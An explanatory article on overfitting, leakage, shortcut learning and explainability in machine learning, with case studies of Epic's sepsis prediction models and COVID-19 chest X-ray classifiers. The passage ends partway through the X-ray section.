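# Overfitting and explainability in deployed machine-learning systems

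## What overfitting and explainability mean

Overfitting and poor explainability are two common problems in machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The resulting rule is called a *model*. A spam filter is a model that takes the text of an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". Other models take a chest X-ray, an application for welfare benefits or a question in plain English. In the strict sense, a model overfits when it has fitted accidental patterns in the examples used to train it, so that it performs worse on new data from the same source. A model is explainable if someone can find out why it gave a particular output.

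People often use "overfitting" loosely, for any model that scores well in testing but performs poorly in use. Several different faults can cause this, and a test that catches one can miss the others.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers start with examples whose correct answers, or *labels*, they already know. They use these examples to pick a good model and to estimate how accurate it will be on new cases. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that using the same examples for both purposes gives an estimate that is too high, because the developers picked the model for its success on those examples.

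The standard remedy is to divide the data into three parts. *Training data* are the examples from which the learning algorithm sets the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*. *Validation data* are a separate portion on which the developers compare candidate models, choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Test data* are a third portion that nobody uses until the choice is final. The validation score slightly overstates the model's performance, since the developers kept whichever candidate did best on it. The test score is free of that bias as long as nobody uses it to choose again. Holding back examples for testing leaves fewer to learn from, so a small dataset yields either a poorer model or a less precise estimate of its performance.

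*Generalisation* is how well a model performs on data outside its training set. The usual measure of the shortfall is the *generalisation gap*:

generalisation gap = error on new data − error on the training data

For a model h that sorts things into classes, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, define the first term as the probability that h mislabels a random new example from the same source, and the second as the share of the n training examples that h mislabels. Leaving aside that they ignore the sign of the difference, this gives:

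gap(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y] − (number of training examples that h mislabels) / n

Nobody has the whole source, so the error on the test data serves as an estimate of the first term. A model with a small gap can still be a bad one. A model that mislabels 40% of the training examples and 40% of the new ones has a gap of zero, but it may be too simple for the task, which statisticians call *underfitting*.

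### Ten points and two curves

Suppose a quantity y equals 2x, and each measurement of y is off by up to 0.5. At x = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the measurements are 2.3, 3.5, 6.2, 8.4, 9.7, 11.9, 14.5, 15.6, 18.1 and 19.8.

The best-fitting straight line is roughly y = 0.09 + 1.98x. It passes through none of the points and typically misses by about 0.3. A polynomial of degree nine, which adds terms in x² through x⁹, has ten coefficients, and exactly one such curve passes through all ten points, so its training error is zero.

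At the next point, x = 11, the true value is 22. The line gives 21.9 and the polynomial gives −66. This is a harsh test because x = 11 lies just beyond the sample, but the polynomial also does worse within the sample's range. At x = 9.5, where the true value is 19, the line gives 18.9 and the polynomial gives 20.7. The polynomial fits the measurement errors in the sample, and new measurements will have different errors.

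The polynomial is also unstable when the data change slightly. Raising the sixth measurement from 11.9 to 12.0 and refitting both curves moves the line's forecast for x = 11 by about 0.01, but moves the polynomial's from −66 to about −41. Grote and colleagues use this sensitivity to explain *capacity*, the richness of the family of curves from which the algorithm can choose. In a high-capacity family, a small change in the data can greatly change which curve fits best. Classical learning theory guarantees that if the capacity is small enough for the sample size, the training error will, with high probability, be close to the error on new data. This guarantee assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data.

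### Faults that an ordinary test can miss

Test data from the same source as the training data expose strict overfitting, as the polynomial's value at 9.5 does, but they are much less effective at exposing distribution shift, shortcuts and leakage.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms no longer predicted infection well. Sometimes the model causes the shift, as when an epidemic forecast influences a lockdown that then changes the epidemic. Shift is not in itself a modelling error. It degrades the performance of almost any model, as *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) notes, and the drop does not mean that the model learned the wrong features.

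A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example, in which a small neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes could appear anywhere, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. At least three rules would have passed the first test: look at the shape, look at the position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on pictures of this kind, so more such pictures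 could not have distinguished between them.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish overfitting from shortcuts by the ordinary test, which an overfitted rule fails and a shortcut passes. Grote and colleagues don't follow this distinction when they call a well-known image classifier prone to overfit. The classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which is strictly a shortcut.

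*Leakage* is information in training or testing that would not be available when someone needs the prediction. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sort it into eight types. Several are procedural errors: having no test set, leaving duplicate records in both the training and test sets, or using the whole dataset to fill in missing values or select features before splitting it. Another is using a feature that reveals the answer, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. In the remaining types, the test set does not match the study's claim because it contains records older than the training data, contains more records of patients in the training data, or omits difficult cases.

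Leakage can create an entire finding. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers on predicting civil wars in which complex models appeared to beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every such paper in their review had leakage, and after correction the complex models did no better in substance. Across other fields as well, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields in their preprint and 294 in the journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023). A running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts include only papers that somebody happened to check, so they are weak evidence of how common leakage is overall.

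Splitting data in ways that risk leakage is still common in some fields. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of models that sort photographs of rubbish. Twenty of them split the photographs into training and test sets without grouping them, and nine did not describe the split. None kept all the photographs of one physical object in the same set, so a model could be tested on a bottle that also appeared in its training data.

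The boundaries between these faults are partly a matter of convention. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when researchers test a model at one hospital and make claims about others, and they cite a pneumonia detector that failed on X-rays from elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues treat pneumonia detection across hospitals as an example of a shortcut, since the model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Both descriptions are fair, because the first concerns the design of the test and the second concerns what the model learned. On the narrower definition of leakage above, the detector had a shortcut, and the move to a new hospital exposed it. *External validation* exposes such faults by testing the finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it.

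### How very large networks upset the textbook account

The two curves suggest that a perfect fit to the training data is a sign of overfitting, as statistics textbooks long taught. But in the 2010s, neural networks routinely fit their training data perfectly and still performed well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) examined this conflict in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so that there was nothing to learn. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but it scored 9.78% on the test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels, and with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, the same network again scored 100% in training but 85.75% on the test.

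So the network could memorise anything, as the degree-nine polynomial can, but it still generalised well when there was a pattern to find. Limited capacity cannot explain why the gap was small in one run and not in the other, because the network had the same capacity in both.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, drew what became the standard curve of error against model size. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe. The error peaks when the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Beyond that point it falls again, typically below its earlier minimum, a pattern called *double descent*. The polynomial above, with ten coefficients for ten points, is at the peak.

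Belkin and colleagues propose that the model fits the data wildly at the peak because it has almost no freedom in how to fit them, whereas with many more parameters there are many perfect fits and training can settle on a smooth one. In a small demonstration, also with ten data points, they fitted a model with 40 adjustable features and then one with 4,000. The overall size of the coefficients, a rough measure of how wild the fit is, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the larger model's curve was smoother.

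Researchers now broadly agree that some preference for simple solutions among the perfect fits helps explain this, but they disagree about how much. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that neither effect is peculiar to neural networks. For example, a polynomial of very high degree can be fitted with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit will be a straight line, because the higher terms would increase the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the same polynomial can still fit them. Wilson also points to long-established theorems that bound the error on new data by the training error plus a term that depends on how compressible the model is. In one application, the bound showed with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters would mislabel at most 16.6% of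 CIFAR-10 pictures.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied, because whether a description is short depends on the language it is written in, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, as such, to good generalisation. The bounds that Wilson cites do not fully answer this objection. They hold for any ranking of models fixed in advance, but they give strong guarantees only if the ranking favours the model that training finds. It remains an assumption about the world that the ranking engineers call "simple" so often suits real data.

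A perfect fit to the training data can still be harmful. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign cases from tempered ones, where fitting noise clearly reduces accuracy, and from catastrophic ones, which occur at the peak of double descent. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that have perfectly memorised the same random labels still differ substantially on unseen inputs. Judging a model therefore requires testing it on new data, because a perfect training score doesn't show how well it generalises.

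### Explanations and opacity

An *interpretable model* is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. Examples include the straight line, which multiplies by 1.98 and adds 0.09, and a short checklist that awards points for age and past illness. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. One common kind is the *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the output. The separate method, which an interpretable model doesn't need, can misdescribe the model. Grote and colleagues cite research showing that the leading explanation methods can be wrong, contradict each other and be deliberately fooled.

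An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds right, whether or not it is. If someone asks why the snow-dependent classifier labelled a picture "wolf", the answer "because of the long muzzle and the pale eyes" would satisfy most people, but it would be false. The true answer, "because the lower half of the picture is white", sounds foolish. People who judge explanations by how sensible they sound will prefer the false one and trust the classifier more because of it.

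Being readable doesn't make a model good either. A person can write out the ten coefficients of the degree-nine polynomial and follow every step from x to y, so the model is interpretable by the definition above, but its forecast is still −66.

People may be unable to understand a model for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three kinds of opacity in systems such as credit scoring and fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, where the code is open to inspection but most people cannot read it. The third arises from machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and an expert can explain code to a lay reader, but publishing millions of parameters does not help anyone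 understand the model.

That last kind of opacity has proved hard to overcome. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call present understanding of neural networks "primitive", although researchers can record every parameter and every step of training. They write that the main obstacle is complexity and not opacity, using "opacity" to mean that something is hidden. Burrell's third kind covers systems that people can't understand even when everything is visible.

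### What a score measures

Many of the models that institutions use to flag people as ill or likely to default give each person a risk score. A common measure of their quality is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose that two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the model misorders only the pair in which the healthy patient scores 0.6 and the ill patient 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

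This number measures only the ordering. Staff on a ward need to know how often an alarm is right. This is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and it depends on where the hospital sets the threshold and how rare the illness is. Calculating it involves *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients whom the model flags, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag.

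If a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% is used on 1,000 patients, of whom 3% are ill, it flags 18 of the 30 ill patients and misses 12. It also flags 10% of the 970 healthy patients, which is 97. Of the 115 patients it flags, 18 are ill, so its positive predictive value is 18/115, or 16%.

If the illness were ten times as common, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 180 true alarms and 70 false ones, so 72% of alarms would be right. The same model can therefore look far better in a study with many ill patients than on a ward with few.

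Plain accuracy is an even worse guide when one outcome is rare, a problem Kapoor and Narayanan also found in their survey. The model in the example correctly classifies 891 of the 1,000 patients, or 89%. A model that never raised an alarm would correctly classify 97% of them but miss every patient with the rare outcome.

### Why the two problems belong together

According to Grote and colleagues, people who can see why a model makes its predictions may notice when it relies on the wrong features. This is the main reason to discuss overfitting, in its loose sense, alongside explainability. For example, a tester who learns that a model uses snow to label an animal a wolf can foresee that it will fail on wolves on bare ground. The tester needs a faithful explanation and some knowledge of wolves, but no new photographs.

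The general hypothesis is that an explanation can show in advance that a model's good score depends on something that will not last. This is more credible for some faults than for others. Shortcuts and giveaway features involve what the model uses, so a faithful explanation could in principle reveal them. Duplicate records in a test set are a defect of the test, and an explanation of the model may not reveal them. No description of the current model can reveal a shift that has not happened yet. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that researchers typically apply methods that score the importance of each input feature to a single trained model, and that these methods are not meant to detect distribution shifts. The paper also uses "shortcut" more broadly, for any association that arises from a hidden common cause, and argues that relying on one is not wrong in itself, since the association may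 be stable. Even a correct explanation therefore only identifies the feature, and whether that feature will keep predicting the answer depends on facts about the hospitals, borrowers or wolves in question.

Some philosophers doubt that explanations are needed. Under *computational reliabilism*, which Grote and colleagues describe, trust in a model rests on validation, tests in varied settings, its record in use and expert judgement. If the validation data represent the conditions of use, an explanation is at best an extra check on plausibility. The weak point is the assumption that the data are representative, because a shortcut does its damage when the test data and the conditions of use differ in a way that nobody has noticed. The history of particular systems can decide between the two views by showing what first exposed the fault, and whether an explanation did so, or could have done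 so, before people began to rely on the score.

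## The Epic sepsis alarm in American hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and no single test confirms the diagnosis. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of about half of American patients, offers hospitals a model to warn staff before a patient develops sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed the first version. Epic later released a second version of a very different kind, and researchers have compared the two on the same patients.

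### Version 1

Epic developed version 1 on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits), as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, date its release to 2018, although one Colorado hospital system already had a licence in 2017. It is a *penalised logistic regression*, one of the simplest kinds of model in common use. Each fact about the patient, such as age, heart rate or a laboratory result, becomes a number x. The model multiplies each number by a fixed weight b, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

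z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Epic's software shows the result as a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff if it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. "Penalised" means that the training procedure counts large weights against the model, so a feature receives a large weight only if it clearly improves the predictions. This is a standard way to reduce overfitting.

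The model's form was simple, but Epic kept the formula proprietary, so in Burrell's terms the opacity came from secrecy rather than the mathematics. Epic told MedCity News (2021) that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs.

### The Michigan validation and Epic's reply

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 in its documentation. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, which compares a model's scores with what happened to new patients. The researchers had to decide which patients counted as having had sepsis and which scores came early enough to count, and both decisions greatly affected the measured performance.

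The Michigan team examined 38,455 hospitalisations, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 840 of the roughly 6,900 hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

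Epic disputed the findings. In the statement that Jercich quotes, the company said that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and that a higher one suited ward doctors and nurses. It pointed to 183 patients in the study whom the model flagged and clinicians might otherwise have missed.

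The point about thresholds answers only part of the criticism. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Finding the 183 patients was a real benefit, but it took about 38 alerts for each one. The complaint about tuning was stronger, and Epic later made local training part of version 2.

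In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Singh says that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis and that the two sides differ over how to define sepsis and when it begins. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so a model trained on these labels partly learns to predict who will be billed for sepsis. Epic had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The patients who most need an alarm are those whose sepsis every doctor overlooks, and they might never be counted as cases.

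Epic also cited a more favourable study from Colorado. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which included an Epic employee among its authors, tested version 1 on 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score, and 44% of flagged patients had sepsis. However, the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and 18% of the hospitalisations met that standard. At Michigan, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases and 17% of the others. With those same rates, about 30% of alerts would have been right instead of 12% if 18% of patients had had sepsis. Much of the apparent advantage in Colorado therefore came from the higher share of patients diagnosed with sepsis.

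The Colorado paper also gave early evidence that alerts could come late. Version 1's score typically crossed the alert threshold seven hours after a patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

### How a doctor's suspicion entered the score

The inputs to version 1 included procedures and medicines, including antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis in a patient with a fever and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and an antibiotic. At the next update, the model receives the antibiotic as a new input, the score rises and an alert appears. If the patient does have sepsis, an ordinary evaluation counts the alert as a success, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the alert appeared.

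An example with invented weights shows how large the effect can be. If a patient's total z is −3.9, the risk is 2% and the score is 2. If an antibiotic order adds 2 to the total, z becomes −1.9 and the score rises to 13, well past a threshold of 6, even though nothing about the patient's body has changed.

Training encourages this because doctors give antibiotics to people they think are infected. An antibiotic order therefore predicts a later sepsis diagnosis very well, and an algorithm trained only to predict the diagnosis will give it a large weight. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call the problem *label leakage*. It resembles the study that predicted high blood pressure from the drugs patients took for it, but it is harder to notice because the antibiotic order is in the record when the model calculates the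 score and is missing only earlier, when a warning would have helped.

Someone who read the formula could have seen that it included antibiotic orders, but a positive weight on them looks medically sensible because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have a serious infection. To notice the problem, the reader would have had to ask when the order enters the record. Even then, the reader could not have told from the weights how much of the model's accuracy depended on such orders.

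### Discarding the late predictions

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured that dependence. They collected the scores that version 1 produced during 77,582 hospitalisations between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each patient, they noted when staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In about 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

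They then evaluated the same model three times, each time discarding more of the late scores. For each hospitalisation they kept the highest score before the cut-off, because an alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
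| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so the flags were no better than choosing patients at random. When the researchers used each type of order as a separate cut-off, blood cultures made the most difference. Counting only scores from before a culture order gave an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.61 for scores from before a fluid order. In University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the work, says the team suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicions.

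Any model does worse early in a stay because it has less data, which could also explain the fall. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first sign of treatment, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is a fair guide, the difficulty of early prediction accounts for about 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and reliance on treatment accounts for much of the rest.

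Using each patient's highest score may also have made the early results look worse. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and had far longer to reach a high score by chance. Even with both qualifications, version 1 still does not work as an early warning, but the fall from 0.87 to 0.47 overstates how much of its accuracy came from copying doctors.

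### Results at other hospitals

The model showed the same weakness in Houston as in Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Only 14.7% of sepsis cases had an alert in the six hours beforehand. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

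Performance also varied widely between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in a 2023 study of more than 800,000 hospitalisations at nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. This is distribution shift, since the hospitals used a model with the same fixed weights on very different patients.

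*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The whole interval is below Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. The spread between sites matters more than the average, because chance explains almost none of it. The three studies are also not fully independent, since two cover overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital. The third supplies the other nine sites.

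A 2023 study that the review did not include used billing codes as its labels and found an AUROC of 0.83, which is at the top of Epic's range and supports Singh's view that much of the dispute was about definitions. The same study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alert. But Dutta, McMurry and colleagues warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) that this before-and-after comparison is open to serious bias. A hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, and its death rate among sepsis patients will fall even if nobody's treatment improves.

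### Version 2

Epic released a new model in 2022. According to company documents that STAT obtained for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before use and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. The new labels follow *Sepsis-3*, an international definition that researchers usually apply to records by looking for signs of a suspected infection (a culture and antibiotics) together with a marked decline in organ function.

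Version 2 is also a more complex kind of model. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, that ends in a number. *Gradient boosting* adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and the final score depends on the sum of all the trees' outputs. Trees can capture combinations that a plain weighted sum misses, such as a laboratory value that matters only in older patients. A person can follow one small tree but can't easily follow the sum of many. Epic selected the model's 66 features from 900 candidates. They still include medicines and procedures, so researchers had to check again whether the model relied on information about treatment.

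Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems after each had switched to it. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the encounters. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which version 2 would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis began | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
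| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis began | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The second row counts only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, which is the test that version 1 had failed. Version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 1, which still ran silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before sepsis began and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

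Most alerts were still false. A hospital trying to catch sepsis in the next 12 hours would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Hospitals also can't simply copy each other's settings, since a threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour to patients without a blood count, which removed 30% of sepsis cases from the evaluation at Michigan.

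All four systems had trained the model on their own past patients before the test. The study therefore shows that a locally trained model kept working on later patients at the same hospital, which is external validation across time, but not how one hospital's version would perform at another. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the Sepsis-3 definition requires, causing some flagged patients to be counted as sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because the rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch.

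Many customers were slow to switch to version 2. Dutta and colleagues cite Epic's figures for May 2025, when 125 organisations used version 1 and 78 used version 2. Wong and colleagues report that by August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### How the definition and the counting change the result

Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals around Boston, without showing the scores to staff. They compared one set of scores from 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition the government uses to grade hospitals' care, and 0.85 for the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to count cases. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the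 definition. The model did best on the grading definition, which it had not trained on, perhaps because that definition places the onset of sepsis latest, leaving more time for evidence to build up.

The mix of patients also raised the overall AUROC. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are easy to rank below patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75.

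The researchers also repeated Kamran's test. Under Sepsis-3, discarding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but discarding those from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion is too generous given the lactate result, though leakage may not explain the whole drop. The positive predictive value, averaged across thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. A rise like that usually means that sepsis was more common among the patients left in the comparison, so the two AUROCs may come from different groups. At the four systems in Wong's study, the lactate cut-off made almost no difference.

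In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) question judging each patient by a single highest score. They tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system, also around Boston. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

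The first method overstates the model's performance because it treats the two groups differently. For a patient with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours beforehand and ignores any false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, it takes the highest score of the whole stay, but at Tufts those stays had a median length of under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. In the Michigan study of version 1, where patients without sepsis stayed for days, a similar method could have understated performance. Hour-by-hour scoring is closer to what staff experience, although its results depend on the time window researchers choose. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced later alerts that mattered.

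The new labels also have a timing problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Emory and MetroHealth, version 2 gave a median warning of less than seven hours. However, eight cases are a small sample, and clinicians on a busy ward may act later than they would on paper. When Wong and colleagues compared alerts with real orders, the alerts that came in time preceded the first order by a median of between 1.4 and 7.1 hours.

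A sepsis score with modest accuracy can still help patients if the hospital responds to it well. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of a sepsis early-warning score in its emergency department, with alerts to doctors and pharmacists. Patients whose alerts were visible to staff received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients whose alerts were hidden. An AUROC cannot establish this benefit, because the benefit depends on what staff do after an alert.

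### Which of these faults were overfitting

Version 1 would be overfitted in the strict sense if it had learned chance patterns in its 405,000 training encounters and did worse on new patients from the same three health systems. Epic has not named those systems, and the outside studies don't measure that drop. Patel and colleagues list overfitting as one possible reason for the gap between Epic's figures and those from outside studies, along with differences between patients, changes over time and different thresholds.

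The Michigan results suggest that overfitting was not the main reason for the alarm's poor performance. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score until discharge, version 1 reached an AUC of 0.87, higher than Epic had reported, at a hospital that had contributed no training data. A model that had mostly memorised chance patterns in its training data would not have done so well there. The figure includes scores from after sepsis had set in, when the task is easier, so it doesn't rule out some overfitting. But the main pattern version 1 had learned, that patients on sepsis treatment tend to have sepsis, also held at Michigan, although it was of little use as a warning.

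Among the other faults, the use of clinicians' orders was leakage, which would have raised the model's score in a test on held-back patients from the original hospitals. The billing codes were the wrong training target, and more data of the same kind could not have corrected that. The differences between hospitals were distribution shift, which local training can reduce. The low positive predictive values come partly from the rarity of sepsis, and they persist in version 2.

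Version 1, a weighted sum with a penalty on its weights, had much less freedom to fit chance patterns in its training data than version 2's boosted trees, yet the trees performed better on new patients at all four of Wong's sites. A simple form protects a model against overfitting, but version 1's errors came mainly from other causes. Removing the leak would not have been enough to fix it, since the comparison model at Michigan, also a penalised logistic regression, used no orders and reached only 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria.

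The improvement can't all be attributed to the trees, because Epic changed the labels and introduced local training at the same time. Wong and colleagues also judged both versions by Sepsis-3, the definition that only version 2 had been trained on. A model without local training reached an AUROC of 0.86 at Tufts, which suggests that local data were not essential to a good score per patient. Measuring how much the complexity itself contributed would require training a logistic regression on version 2's data and labels and testing it against version 2, which none of these studies did.

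## COVID-19 X-ray classifiers that learned the hospital instead of the disease

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratory tests were scarce in some places, and researchers hoped neural networks could detect the disease in ordinary chest X-rays. Many papers soon reported networks that did so with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) investigated what such networks had learned.

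The team could not test the published networks because researchers usually share instructions for building a network rather than the trained network itself, DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Instead, the team built a representative network, varied its design and training, and audited hundreds of versions. All of them were research models, so no patient's treatment depended on them.

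### Positive and negative images from different places

DeGrave and colleagues assembled their training data in the usual way for the time. They took 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 from the hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 408 X-rays of patients with the disease from a public collection compiled from websites and figures in scientific papers.

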